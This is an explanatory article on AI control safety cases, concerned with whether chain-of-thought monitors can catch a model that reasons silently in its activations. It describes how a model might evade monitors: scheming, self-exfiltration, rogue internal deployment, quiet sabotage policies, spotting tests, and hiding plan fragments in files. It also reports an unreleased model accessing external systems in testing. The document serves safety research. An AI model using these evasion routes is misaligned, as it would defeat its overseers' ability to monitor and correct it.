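# Opaque reasoning capacity as an explicit assumption in AI control safety cases

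## What a control safety case is and why hidden reasoning matters to it

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a stated setting. Engineers have long written them for nuclear plants and railways. Since about 2024, researchers, AI developers and government institutes have been developing them for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. A control safety case rests on a control argument, the claim that the safeguards around a model would hold even if the model were trying to defeat them. Many such arguments rely on a monitor that reads what the model writes while it works towards an answer. Such a monitor has no access to reasoning that never becomes text. The strength of the argument therefore depends on the model's opaque reasoning capacity, which is the most step-by-step reasoning it could do in its internal states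 alone, whether or not it does so.

### Claims, arguments and evidence

According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), Britain's nuclear industry was the first to formally adopt the safety case, in 1965. Before that, assurance in industries such as energy and transport mostly meant following design rules. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) recounts how accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s led critics to object that a developer could follow every rule without assessing whether the whole system was safe. A safety case makes the developer responsible for showing that the whole system is safe. Reviewers treat the system as unsafe until the developer gives convincing reasons to think otherwise, and in nuclear power, petrochemicals and rail, a regulator must accept the case before granting a licence.

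Buhl and colleagues divide a safety case into four parts. The objective is the top claim, such as that the yearly probability of an event killing a thousand or more people is below one in ten million. The arguments break that claim into smaller ones and explain why the evidence supports them. The evidence is observable facts such as test results. The scope lists the conditions under which the case holds, including its assumptions.

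*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) uses car brakes as an example, though for a different purpose. The claim is that the driver can always stop. Tests show that the brake cable very rarely snaps, but this doesn't establish the claim, because a failure too rare to turn up in testing will turn up once enough cars are on the road. So the designers give each wheel its own brake and argue that the driver will be unable to stop only if all the brakes fail together. Suppose, for illustration, that each of four brakes fails on one trip in ten thousand. If the failures are independent, all four fail together on one trip in 10<sup>16</sup>. If the four cables came from the same bad batch, the figure could be close to one in ten thousand again, and no test of a single cable would reveal this. Nearly all of the safety in this case comes from assuming that the failures are independent,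 and a reader who saw only the test results would not know about that assumption.

Buhl and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, even in the industries that already use them, and that critics accuse them of creating false assurance, though most practitioners consider them effective. The method is newer in AI. In *Safety cases at AISI*, written in 2024, the UK government's AI Security Institute said it believed nobody could yet build a full safety case for models much more advanced than those of the time. It planned to publish sketches, which are best guesses at what the arguments and evidence would look like. The list on its *Safety Cases* page runs from December 2024 to June 2025 and includes one sketch of a control case.

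### Three grounds for calling a model safe

Clymer and colleagues sort the arguments a developer could make by what the developer would claim about the model. In an inability argument, the developer claims that the model could not cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting, even on unmonitored servers with plenty of computing power. The usual evidence is that the model fails proxy tasks that are easier than causing a catastrophe, even after developers have trained it specifically to succeed at them.

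In a trustworthiness argument, developers accept that the model could do great harm but claim that it reliably would not. This claim is much harder to support, because a model that behaves well only until it sees a good opportunity to misbehave would pass the same tests as one that always behaves well. Clymer and colleagues think that making a conservative argument of this kind for advanced systems will probably require fundamental research advances.

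In a control argument, the developer assumes that the model is pursuing its best available strategy for causing a catastrophe, and so does not need to establish the model's actual goals. A red team, whose job is to attack the system, then lists the strategies open to such a model and tries to show that the model could not carry out any of them against the safeguards in place. Like an inability argument, a control argument is about capability, but the capability at issue is the ability to get past the safeguards and cause harm. The developer therefore needs an estimate of what the model can do at its most capable, which evidence about its usual behavior does not provide. (Clymer and colleagues have a fourth category, deference to credible AI advisers, for systems too complex for people to judge.)

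Clymer and colleagues and Buhl and colleagues expected developers to start with inability arguments, which would stop holding as models improved. Later events fit this expectation. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported in August 2026 that an unreleased OpenAI model had accessed external systems during internal cyber testing. The same month, OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for deployment for two weeks, in part to expand its monitoring coverage. A developer in that position can no longer base its whole case on what the model is unable to do, so the case depends more on safeguards.

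### Tokens, the forward pass and the chain of thought

A language model handles text as tokens, units about the size of a short word or a piece of a longer one. The model turns each token into a long list of numbers, which a stack of layers recalculates one layer at a time. Researchers call these intermediate numbers activations, and people cannot read them as they read text. One run through all the layers is a forward pass, which in a standard language model produces one token. The software adds that token to the end of the text and runs the model again to get the next.

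The chain of thought is the text a model writes while working towards an answer. It began as a prompting technique, after users found that models did better on hard problems when asked to think out loud first. Developers now train reasoning models to do this at length. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) is a position paper by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere. It points out that this training mostly rewards the final answer rather than the chain of thought, so the model is under less pressure to make its reasoning look harmless than to make its answers look harmless. In the paper's examples, models about to cheat on a task often said so plainly in their chain of thought.

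That is why monitoring the chain of thought looks attractive. But whether it can support a control argument depends on the kind of reasoning a model would need to do to cause harm.

### Serial and parallel work

In serial reasoning, each step needs the result of the step before. For example, squaring 12, adding 7 and keeping the last two digits gives 51. Doing the same to 51 gives 08, then 71, and so on for ten rounds. Nobody can start the fifth round before finishing the fourth, so ten people would complete the calculation no faster than one.

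Looking up the capitals of ten countries takes roughly as much work as the calculation, but no answer depends on any other. Ten people with ten atlases could therefore finish in the time of a single lookup. The longest chain of dependent steps is one, compared with ten in the calculation.

Some tasks need fewer serial steps than they seem to. Adding ten numbers one at a time takes nine additions in a row, but helpers who add pairs of numbers at the same time, and then add the results in pairs, need only four rounds. Memory can also reduce the number of steps. The earlier calculation has only a hundred possible starting points, and someone who had memorized all hundred answers would need no intermediate steps. The number of serial steps depends on the method as well as the task, so it is hard to say that a dangerous task *requires* a given number of them.

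### Why long reasoning has to pass through text

Nearly all frontier models use some form of the transformer, which can do much more parallel work than serial work in a single pass. Each layer does many calculations at once, but a step that needs the result of an earlier step must happen in a higher layer, or at least later within the same one. The number of layers therefore limits how many serial steps the model can do in one pass.

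When the model processes the next token, it can only partly carry on where it left off. Each layer can draw on activations from earlier positions in the text, but those activations come from the layer below, so information that passes to a later token also moves up the network, never down. Korbak and colleagues base their argument on this fact. Results in the upper layers can reach the lower layers again only if the model turns them into a token and reads that token back in at the bottom. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, a talk on the paper, Korbak (2025) picked one activation high in the network and another lower down at a later token, and noted that every path from the first to the second runs through visible text.

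A toy model with four layers, each doing exactly one round of the calculation above, would need three passes to complete the ten rounds. The first pass starts from 12 and computes 51, 08, 71 and 48. If the model writes "48", the second pass can start there and reach 88 after four more rounds. If it then writes "88", the third pass can do the last two rounds. The model therefore has to write two intermediate results. A longer prompt would not change this, because extra tokens let the network do more work in parallel but don't add layers. The ten capitals, by contrast, need no intermediate text, because the model could retrieve all ten in the same layer. It writes tokens only to report the answers.

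Real networks have far more layers than this, and their layers don't match the steps a person would take. One layer may do less than a round of such a calculation, or it may do several simple operations at once. So the argument shows that unwritten chains of reasoning have a maximum length, which the technical literature calls *opaque serial depth*, but it doesn't show how much useful planning fits within that length.

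There seems to be agreement that a ceiling exists. The *Issue Brief* (2026) from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, accepts that standard architectures cannot do long sequences of reasoning without the chain of thought. It counts mixture-of-experts models among these architectures. In such models, each token passes through only some of the network's parts, which makes the network wider but not deeper. Both the brief and Korbak and colleagues warn that other architectures could let a model reason at length in its activations, in which case the argument would no longer apply.

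Korbak and colleagues sum up their position as the "externalized reasoning property", which combines two claims. The first is that for sufficiently difficult tasks, a transformer must use the chain of thought as working memory to hold intermediate results. This follows from the architecture. The second is that people can by default understand what the model writes there. This is an observation about present models, which learned from human text and mostly still use words as people do. Nothing in the architecture prevents a model from using tokens to mean things that people can't decipher. The property also doesn't guarantee that the incriminating part of the reasoning will appear in the chain of thought. A model might write out the laborious, innocent part of a task and do a short piece of harmful reasoning without writing it down.

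### The assumption a monitor brings with it

Korbak and colleagues distinguish between a model that needs to write out its reasoning to finish a task and one that merely tends to. Most of the encouraging examples of monitors catching misbehaviour don't show which was the case. This hardly matters for everyday oversight, since a monitor that catches careless models is worth having. But a control argument assumes a model that is trying to defeat the safeguards, and such a model would drop a habit that gave it away. The developer can therefore rely on the chain of thought only where the model needs it to do the task. Korbak and colleagues accept that where a task does not require thinking out loud, a clean chain of thought is not strong evidence of safety.

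In March 2024, Clymer and colleagues judged that the language models of that time were not far from being able to scheme within a single forward pass. By scheming they meant getting from a goal the developers would reject to the conclusion that the model should hide it, which takes only a short chain of reasoning. They thought models might struggle more to tell a real opportunity for misbehaviour from a trap set by the developer, since this could take several steps of logic. Their assessment is old and is weak evidence about current models, but the distinction still seems right. The danger depends less on whether a model can silently have a bad thought than on whether it can silently work out a plan good enough to succeed. Korbak and colleagues leave open whether the most serious harms require difficult reasoning, but they think many of them probably do, especially those that involve planning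 ahead and avoiding detection.

The assumption, then, is this: *the model cannot do enough serial reasoning without writing it down to cause a catastrophe and get past the safeguards.*

A safety case can easily leave out its assumption about how much reasoning a model can do without writing it down. For example, a developer that wants a model to write code for its internal systems might claim in its safety case that the model cannot sabotage the code without being caught. Its evidence is that an automated monitor reads every chain of thought and flagged 98 of 100 sabotage plans in testing. All 100 plans were written down, because the monitor can only flag what it can read. A year later, the developer replaces the model with a successor that can work out the same plans in its activations. The monitor and its test score are unchanged, so all the evidence in the safety case is still true, but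 the claim that the model cannot sabotage the code without being caught may now be false.

The document lacks an argument connecting the evidence to the claim. Feakins and colleagues find a similar fault in a published AI safety case framework, where a claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattack rests directly on evidence, with no argument for why the evidence is enough. "We monitor the chain of thought" has the same defect, because it describes a safeguard without stating the premise that makes it sufficient. The reader has to supply that premise, much as the reader of the cable tests had to assume independence.

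Buhl and colleagues sketch a safety case whose assumptions include an allowance for how much more capable the system might become through better prompting and further training. Their sketch requires a new safety case once the system has used up that allowance. A developer could treat opaque reasoning the same way, by stating how much of it a model could do without invalidating the case and what would show that the model had exceeded that limit.

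The premise that a model does its thinking in text can be useful without being exactly true. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) borrow the philosopher Catherine Elgin's term "felicitous falsehood" for a simplification that is true enough for the decision at hand, and they want safety cases to identify and defend their simplifications. The premise is a simplification because every transformer does some reasoning within each forward pass that nobody reads. Whether it is true enough depends on how much reasoning that is and on what the developer proposes to let the model do.

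## Where the assumption sits in the argument

To support the claim that a model cannot do enough unwritten reasoning to cause a catastrophe, a safety case needs estimates of how much reasoning the catastrophe requires and how much the model can do without writing it down. It also needs reason to believe that a monitor will catch whatever the model does write down. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (Schulz, 2025) outlines such a case.

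### A case in two halves

Schulz starts from experiments showing that models can reach answers through considerations they never write down, and that they sometimes write a justification unrelated to how they got the answer. The absence of a thought from the chain of thought therefore doesn't prove that the model never had it. Schulz addresses this by splitting the safety case into two arguments. The developer argues first that the model cannot cause a catastrophe without a chain of thought, and second that a monitor would detect any dangerous ability the chain of thought adds.

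His example is self-exfiltration, in which a model copies its own weights (the numbers that make up the trained network) to a computer outside the developer's control. The developer runs the usual tests of this ability but prevents the model from writing intermediate reasoning. If the model fails, a successful attempt would have to involve written reasoning, and the monitor is meant to flag any reasoning about exfiltration. The division matters only for a model that passes the tests with written reasoning and fails without it, because the monitor is unnecessary if the model fails both ways and doesn't restrain it if it passes both ways.

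This puts an inability argument inside the control argument. The developer no longer claims that the model is incapable of the harm, but still claims that it would be incapable without its written reasoning. The standard of evidence that Clymer and colleagues set for inability arguments therefore still applies, so the model has to fail without written reasoning even after the developer has tried hard to make it succeed.

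On the other hand, with this division Schulz doesn't need the chain of thought to be a faithful record of the model's reasoning. The model can add irrelevant remarks and leave out harmless reasoning, as long as it can't cause the harm using only reasoning it doesn't write down.

Testing the harm directly has the weakness that the result is nearly pass or fail. A model that fails every exfiltration test without its chain of thought might be far from passing or one release away, and it would score zero in both cases. Measuring how close it is requires a graded score.

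### Four premises

Let *R* be the least serial reasoning that any harmful plan requires, and let *C* be the model's opaque reasoning capacity. The argument then has four premises:

1. Any plan that would cause the harm and get past the safeguards needs at least *R* of serial reasoning.
2. The model can do at most *C* of serial reasoning opaquely, meaning between one readable piece of text and the next.
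3. *C* is below *R* by a stated margin.
4. Reasoning that passes through text is legible to the monitor, and the monitor catches it.

If all four hold, no such plan can succeed without the monitor catching it. The numbered premises up to the margin serve the same role as Schulz's inability argument. Separating *R* from *C* is useful in practice because different decisions change them. Replacing the model changes *C*, while giving the same model new permissions or loosening a safeguard can lower *R*.

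If some harmful plan needs less reasoning than *R*, the model could carry it out behind a clean chain of thought, however good the monitor is. If the model's true capacity is higher than *C*, it could do the same with any plan that needs no more than that capacity. If both figures are right but too close together, there may be no danger, but the developer can't know this, because an ordinary error in either estimate would close the gap. And if the text is illegible, or the monitor misses what is there, the model still has to write its reasoning down, but doing so doesn't expose the plan. Schulz reports that models can learn to evade a monitor given enough training against it, so legibility and detection need separate tests.

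The monitor's logs would not reveal a mistake about *R* or *C*. A developer would see a year without alerts if the model had never attempted anything, but also if it had been doing its harmful reasoning in its activations. Monitoring records can therefore support the claim about detection but not the claims about capacity.

The evidence for both quantities also tends to err in the unsafe direction. Each task that a model solves silently gives a lower bound on *C*, and each workable plan that a red team finds gives an upper bound on *R*, but the safety case needs an upper bound on *C* and a lower bound on *R*. Because testing is always incomplete, it underestimates *C* and overestimates *R*, and both errors make the gap look wider than it is. The architecture does give an upper bound on *C*, but only in computation steps, and there is no established way to convert those into the working time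 or difficulty that people would use to estimate *R*.

Besides absorbing error, a larger margin gives the monitor more intermediate results to read. A plan that needs *R* of serial reasoning has to be cut into pieces no longer than *C*, with a readable result between each piece and the next. It therefore needs at least ⌈*R*/*C*⌉ pieces (*R*/*C* rounded up) and produces at least ⌈*R*/*C*⌉ − 1 readable results. In the toy model with four layers and ten rounds of calculation, this gives three passes and two written numbers. If a plan needs an hour of reasoning and the model can do three minutes silently, the plan must appear in the text at least 19 times. If the model can do 20 minutes silently, the minimum falls to two, and at 40 minutes it falls to one. Minutes of work don't divide as neatly as layers, so these figures are only illustrative, but they show that the monitor loses most of these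 readable results well before *C* reaches *R*. A model that writes out only the innocent part of a task also has less to disguise when there is one intermediate result than when there are nineteen.

### Needing to write and tending to write

Comparing *C* with *R* is a way to establish necessity, Korbak and colleagues' term for a model's need to write out its reasoning. They call the tendency to do so propensity. Schulz makes the same distinction using terms from Scott Emmons and colleagues, who separate chain of thought "as computation" from chain of thought "as rationalization". In Emmons and colleagues' experiments, models reported their reasoning steps faithfully when they needed the text to reach the answer, but the text could be an afterthought when they didn't. Schulz expects that later models may learn to obscure even the reasoning they need to write.

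Necessity and propensity call for different tests. To establish necessity, a tester removes the chain of thought and checks that the model fails. To measure propensity, the tester leaves the chain of thought in place and counts how often the model mentions something it could have left out. Korbak and colleagues point out that existing tests of faithfulness don't separate the two and mostly use simple question answering.

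A control argument can rely on a model's written reasoning only when the model needs to write it out to do the task, since a model trying to defeat the safeguards would stop writing out reasoning it could do silently. Suppose a model reveals a forbidden intention in 95 of 100 tests, on tasks it could have done silently. The 95% figure has no bearing on how often the monitor would catch a model that is trying to hide the intention, so it can't be used even as a weak lower limit.

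Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on AI control, adds that propensity is easier to lose in a model with a large opaque capacity. Its researchers list several pressures that could push misaligned reasoning out of the text. Training a model to produce acceptable answers can also change the reasoning it writes before them. When developers repeatedly fix the problems that a monitor finds, the remaining problems are disproportionately ones the monitor can't see. A misaligned model might also have its own motive for leaving such reasoning out. Redwood expects these pressures to do some harm in current models but much more in models that can reason at length without text, because those models could do the task without writing out their reasoning.

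When *C* rises enough that a model no longer needs to write out its reasoning, its habit of doing so also becomes less reliable. This weakens a developer's fallback argument that the model still writes out nearly everything in practice.

A model's propensity to reason openly is still useful outside the control argument. Schulz thinks that chain of thought monitoring could support a trustworthiness argument as well as a control argument, with testers reading the model's reasoning for signs of bad aims during extensive red teaming before release. However, a model that had learned to leave those aims out of its reasoning would pass. In deployment, the developer can keep running a monitor that relies on this propensity, but should give it no credit in the control argument.

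### Why the gravest plans might need long reasoning

Most published work concerns *C*. For *R* there is an argument, some supporting theory and no measurement.

Redwood makes the argument in an appendix to its proposal for measuring opaque reasoning. It introduces the term "serially-loaded concerning tasks" for harmful tasks that seem to need a lot of step-by-step thought. Its three examples are a rogue internal deployment, in which copies of a model run on the developer's computers without the developer's oversight; performing well in training so as to gain power later; and plotting to disempower humanity. A model could consider many strategies for such a task in parallel, much as it could recall ten capital cities at once. But at some point it might have to work out what would go wrong with one strategy, revise it and check again, with each revision depending on the one before. If the model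 can do little serial reasoning opaquely, it has to do that work in text.

Redwood's researchers write only that a model "might need" to develop a strategy in this way. They accept that models can do some bad things without much opaque reasoning, but say they are "hoping" that many of the worrying ones are hard to do without it.

Complexity theory, which classifies problems by the resources needed to solve them, offers some support. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, Google DeepMind, 2026) treats a forward pass as a circuit, a network of simple operations whose depth is its longest chain of dependent steps. Under widely believed conjectures, an ordinary computer can solve some problems in reasonable time that no shallow circuit of reasonable size can solve. One of these is planning in a Markov decision process, a standard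 mathematical model of a series of choices in which the next situation depends partly on the choice made and partly on chance. Brown-Cohen and colleagues infer that a network of limited depth would struggle to do much planning within one forward pass.

The result concerns the right kind of task, but it can't supply a value for *R*. It describes how the required depth grows as planning problems get larger, and it applies to methods that solve every problem of the kind. A particular plan might be small enough to fit within a network a hundred layers deep. A model trying to cause harm also needs only a plan that works, which can be much easier to find than the best one. The theory makes it reasonable to think that planning has a serial core, but it doesn't establish whether the core of a given harmful plan takes two minutes or two days.

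*R* also depends on what the model already knows. A model that has read a description of a strategy can recall it without deriving it, just as someone who had memorized the answers could skip the rounds of calculation in the earlier example. Redwood raises a related concern about distillation, the practice of training one model on another's outputs. Distillation might give a model with little opaque capacity an ability it couldn't have worked out alone. So a developer can't use the same estimate of *R* for a type of harm across all models. The estimate should count only the reasoning a model has left to do at deployment.

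Judgments differ on how much reasoning strategic good behaviour in training requires. Redwood counts it among the tasks that need a lot, while Clymer and colleagues thought that scheming, which is similar, took only a short chain of reasoning. They may have different parts of the task in mind. Concluding that a goal is best hidden takes little reasoning, and after years of public discussion a model could remember that conclusion instead of working it out. Hiding the goal well over many months of training, from people who are looking for it, plausibly takes more.

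### Harms that need little thought

Some harms fall below any useful value of *R* because they need no plan. An agent with authority to make payments can send a large one to the wrong account. An agent that manages a database can delete it, along with the backups if it manages those too. Korbak and colleagues expect this problem to grow as people routinely trust AI systems with more high-stakes tasks.

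The objection is correct, but the developer can answer it by narrowing the claim. For any route to catastrophe that involves no monitorable reasoning, Schulz requires a separate safety case that does not rely on the chain of thought. In practice the developer would list the harms that the deployment makes possible and sort them by how much reasoning each would take. The case can rely on the monitor for harms that take more reasoning than the model can do opaquely. The rest need another safeguard, such as a limit on the size of payments or a rule that a person must approve deletions.

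Such limits can also raise *R*. If deleting the backups requires a second person's approval, the model has to deceive that person or find another way to delete them, and both take more thought than issuing a command. *R* depends on the whole setting, part of which the developer controls. But closing every short route to harm can make an agent less useful, since it may have to ask permission before doing most of its job.

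The sorting can go wrong only by classing a harm that needs little thought as one that needs a lot, because the red team missed a shortcut. The argument then gives no protection against that harm. It is safer to class a harm as needing little thought unless there is evidence that it needs a lot.

### Short episodes, repeated many times

A harder objection concerns agents that work for hours or days. The limit *C* applies to each stretch of opaque reasoning, and a long task contains very many stretches. If a model can do three minutes of silent reasoning once, it can do so repeatedly, and it isn't obvious why the total should stay small.

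One reply is that separate episodes add up to a long plan only if the model carries results from one to the next, which means storing them somewhere. If it can store them only in text, the monitor can read them. This reply is partly right, and we can test it by examining the places where a model could store results.

The obvious candidate is the network itself. Later tokens draw on activations from earlier ones, as Schulz notes, so a conclusion that the model reached silently can influence what it does much later. Results therefore don't persist only in text. The reply still holds because activations move only up the network. In the four-layer toy model, if one pass reaches a result in its third layer, a later pass can pick it up in the fourth, with no layers left after that. If the first pass reaches its result in the fourth layer, no later pass can use it unless the model writes it down.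 The longest unwritten chain is still four layers, however many passes the model runs, so the model can't start a new full-length episode from an unwritten result.

An agent can also store reasoning in its surroundings by editing files, leaving comments in code and sending messages, then reading them back later. Redwood counts text memories, written summaries and messages between agents as readable steps, so they don't increase the amount of reasoning a system can do opaquely. This helps a safety case only if the monitor reads them too. Schulz notes that a model stopped from using its reasoning section can do the same work in its reply to the user. "Text" in the fourth premise therefore has to mean everything the model writes and can consult again, and the monitor has to recognize part of a plan in a project file as readily as in a paragraph of reasoning.

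The storage reply fails if the system has a memory made of stored activations. The model can read from such a memory, reason further and write the result back, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues conclude that the network's size then doesn't limit the chain. A developer who wants to use the reply has to rule out such a memory explicitly.

The model needs no store if a plan is short enough to work out afresh within each episode. A model with the same weights will tend to reach the same conclusion in similar situations, so a simple standing policy, such as doing slightly worse work on a certain kind of project, could guide thousands of separate decisions without ever appearing in text. The storage reply doesn't apply to harms of this kind, because their *R* is the reasoning needed for one decision, however long the damage takes to build up.

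More moments also make an easy opening more likely. Suppose one moment in a hundred offers an opening that the model could exploit with a few minutes of thought. Over 200 independent moments, the chance that at least one appears is 1 − 0.99<sup>200</sup>, or about 87%. The model can let the other moments pass without losing anything or leaving any sign. *R* should therefore be the reasoning needed at the easiest moment the deployment is likely to include, which will be lower for a week-long task than for a ten-minute one.

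The reply does protect against an important threat, that a model with a small *C* could silently develop a long plan by revising it over many episodes, provided that the model's only memory is text and the monitor reads all of it. Slow accumulation and lucky openings need other safeguards.

### Whether three minutes is enough

*C* and *R* need a common unit. The current one is the no-CoT time horizon, which is how long humans take to do tasks that a model solves 50% of the time without written reasoning. Ward, Gould and Woodruff estimate it at about three minutes for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a post summarizing their paper *Think Fast*. The post also includes a judgment about what a three-minute horizon would allow.

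They think it might be enough for some single decisions: whether to comply with an instruction, whether a situation looks like a test, or which of several visible options to take. They think it is probably not enough for complex long-term reasoning about gaining power, such as deciding to behave well in training for ulterior reasons or to collude with other copies of the model. They think twenty-five minutes, which their trend would reach by 2030, would enable much more subversion.

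This is informed opinion, since Ward and colleagues tested models on benchmarks, some of which involve scheming, but did not time anyone carrying out a harmful plan. One item on their short list, recognizing a test, is also a problem for a control argument. If a model can do this within three minutes' worth of silent reasoning, then telling a real opportunity from a trap is already a low obstacle, although Clymer and colleagues expected it to be the harder step.

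The question became more pressing with GPT-6 Astra, the flagship model that OpenAI began releasing in September 2026. A rough estimate put its opaque reasoning capacity at 15 to 40 minutes. In an online discussion of the estimate, one person argued that even four minutes is ample for a person to consider whether to escape and to think of harmless-looking ways to investigate it, and that a model could do this any number of times during a long task. On this view, Astra might already be impossible to monitor in the ways that matter. Another person replied that 15 to 60 minutes is still too little for real long-term planning, evading good monitors or self-exfiltration, provided that the company is competent and the measured figures reflect the model's real ability, but doubted both conditions.

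Both sides accepted roughly the same range for *C* but disagreed about *R*. The pessimist was thinking of how long it takes to form a bad intention and begin exploring, while the other side was thinking of how long it takes to succeed against competent opposition. A control argument needs the second of these, since its claim is that the model can't get past the safeguards. But the pessimist's point about repetition still matters, because exploration that leaves useful results in ordinary files can shorten the reasoning that remains. And if *R* is high only when the monitors are good, a developer can't use a value of *R* from a better-run company.

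Human minutes are an awkward unit for both *R* and *C*. A person spends part of any three minutes reading, remembering and doing small sums, which a network can do in parallel or by recall, so a three-minute horizon doesn't amount to three minutes of deliberation. If the developer also measures *R* by timing skilled people on the reasoning parts of a plan, some of the distortion should cancel out. How much depends on how closely planning resembles the mathematics, coding and puzzles used to estimate *C*. A developer who uses this unit should also state the assumption that they are similar.

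### Writing the assumption into the case

Companies that build on someone else's model also need to see the assumption. Barrett and colleagues tested their method on a fictional robotics company that wants an AI agent to write code for its robots. They concluded that such customers would benefit from a component safety case, covering the model alone, which they could use in their own control argument. Developers don't currently provide these. The customer knows its own permissions and safeguards, so it is better placed to estimate *R*, while only the developer can say much about *C*. A clause that gives a single verdict on both would be hard for the customer to reuse.

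Barrett and colleagues' worked case also considers capability growth during the period a claim covers, which is a reason to give the clause an end date. The margin is best stated as a ratio, because a ratio converts directly into growth. For example, a factor of four allows for two doublings of *C*. The clause should define *C* at a much lower success rate than the usual 50%, since a model that solves a ten-minute problem one time in three can still be dangerous if it gets many attempts.

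A clause for a model that writes code for its developer might read as follows. The numbers are invented.

The safety case assumes that, without written reasoning, the model solves fewer than 1 in 100 reasoning tasks that take a skilled person 10 minutes or more (*C* = 10 minutes). It also assumes that every plan on the attached list needs at least 60 minutes of such reasoning to succeed against the safeguards (*R* = 60 minutes). A separate argument, which does not rely on the monitor, covers shorter plans. The case requires *R* to be at least four times *C*, and the present ratio is six. The assumption covers the model as a coding agent with the listed permissions and no memory or channel except text that the monitor reads. The evidence for *C* comes from tests without written reasoning, run after training to raise the scores, and the evidence for *R* comes from timed red-team exercises against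 the same safeguards. The assumption lapses after six months, or on any change to the model, its permissions or the monitor.

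## Stating the limit as a property of the architecture

A developer can estimate a model's opaque reasoning capacity, *C*, by testing the finished model, or derive an upper limit on it from the network's design. The obvious limit is the number of layers, but engineers have no fixed rule for what counts as a layer, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues count a smaller unit. They ask whether a step that only rescales numbers is a layer, and whether an attention layer, which gathers information from the whole text, should count for more than a simple one.

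### The network as a circuit

Brown-Cohen and colleagues translate a network into a circuit of simple operations called gates. A gate either combines two numbers, for instance by adding or multiplying them, or applies a fixed function to a single number. Each gate counts as one step, and the circuit's depth is the number of steps on its longest path.

Their worked example is a small network with one input, two hidden layers of four units and one output. Each unit in the first hidden layer multiplies the input by a weight and replaces a negative result with zero, which takes two steps. Each unit in the second hidden layer multiplies its four inputs by weights at the same time (one step), adds the products in pairs (two steps) and replaces a negative result with zero (one step). The output takes one multiplication step and two addition steps. The depth is therefore 2 + 4 + 3 = 9, although the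 network does 47 operations in all. If both hidden layers had eight units, the network would do 159 operations, but its depth would rise only to 11.

Many different circuits can compute the same function, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues define a network's depth as that of the shallowest one. This way, the depth doesn't depend on how programmers wrote the network. Without a limit on circuit size, however, every network would count as shallow, even one that reasons at length in its activations, because a circuit could in principle store the answer to every possible input and look it up in few dependent steps. Such a table would be exponentially large, so the definition limits the circuit's size to some fixed power of the number of parameters (the network's learned weights).

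Finding the shallowest circuit for a real network is probably intractable. But any correct circuit gives an upper bound on the minimum depth, so a developer only needs to produce one and measure its longest path.

### Cutting the circuit at readable steps

Brown-Cohen and colleagues cover everything a language model writes by joining one copy of the network per token into a single large circuit, where each copy's output feeds into the later ones. The longest path through this circuit grows with every token. They then mark certain points as readable and define the opaque serial depth as the longest stretch between one readable point and the next.

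In an ordinary transformer, every token is a readable point. The longest stretch of computation between readable points is the forward pass that produces the last token, because that pass processes the most text. As in the four-layer toy model, writing more tokens adds no layers to that stretch.

Suppose the network has *L* layers, represents each token with *d* numbers and is working on a text of *n* tokens. Its opaque serial depth grows in proportion to *L*(log *n* + log *d*). Doubling the number of layers therefore doubles the depth, while doubling the length of the text or the width of the network adds only a few steps per layer, because the network adds the extra numbers in pairs. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also analyse designs that carry activations forward without turning them into text. In some of these, the depth grows in proportion to the number of tokens or of steps not written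 as text.

All of this depends on which points someone marks as readable, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues concede that no precise technical definition of readability exists. They suggest either testing whether people who see only the text at that point can correctly answer questions about what the model is doing, or looking at how training shaped the outputs. A model that learned to predict human writing should use words roughly as people do, because this makes its predictions accurate. Other training pressures weaken this argument. They think that reinforcement learning on hard problems has so far shaped the chain of thought less than the original training on text, but that much more reinforcement learning could make it harder to interpret.

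### Bounds for the Gemma 3 models

Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated the depth of Google's Gemma 3 models, whose designs are public, at the longest text each model accepts. They did this by hand, with an AI model drafting the calculations for people to check, and again with an automated tool.

| Model | Layers | Depth, by hand | Depth, from the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 26 | 4,490 | 5,728 |
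| Gemma 3 4B | 34 | 6,206 | 7,958 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 48 | 8,754 | 11,268 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 62 | 11,662 | 14,856 |

The largest model has about 27 times as many parameters as the smallest but only 2.6 times the depth. Each layer contributes between 173 and 188 steps in all four models, so depth within this family is nearly proportional to the number of layers. Text length has little effect. For the smallest model, going from about a thousand tokens to 32,768 adds 40 steps to a total of more than 4,400.

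The tool reads a model's code in JAX, a Google programming library, and adds up the depth of each operation along the longest path. It runs in seconds, while a careful calculation by hand can take hours. Its figures are about 28% too high because it counts every operation as written. For example, it counts adding a constant after a long sum as an extra step, although the constant could be included in the sum. An overestimate is the safer error because a safety case needs an upper bound on the depth. The tool needs only the architecture, not a trained model, but if a new design uses operations it doesn't support, someone has to work out their depth by hand.

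Brown-Cohen and colleagues also used the tool to compare dense models, which use all their parameters for every token, with mixture-of-experts models, which use only some. The tool gave a depth of 4,096 steps for a mixture-of-experts model with 11 billion active parameters out of 91 billion, and 11,268 steps for Gemma 3 12B. They conclude that mixture-of-experts designs probably have lower depth. This is plausible, since experts add width rather than depth, but the comparison is weak evidence for it. The mixture-of-experts model had only 28 layers to Gemma's 48, and the tool measured it on a text of 512 tokens instead of a full-length one. The difference is much smaller per layer, at about 146 steps against 235. Some of that difference may come from Gemma's additional rescaling steps, which make up 50 of the 179 steps in a typical layer of the 12B model in the hand calculation.

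### What Redwood counts as readable

Redwood Research published its own version of the measure, NLS depth, on its blog on 10 September 2026. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, present it as a paper. NLS depth also measures the longest stretch between readable points, but it has a more specific rule for what counts as readable. An output counts if it is "natural-language-rooted", which requires four things:

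- The model first learned to produce the output by imitating material that people can understand. Code, images and audio qualify as well as text, and so does the writing of another model whose own outputs are natural-language-rooted.
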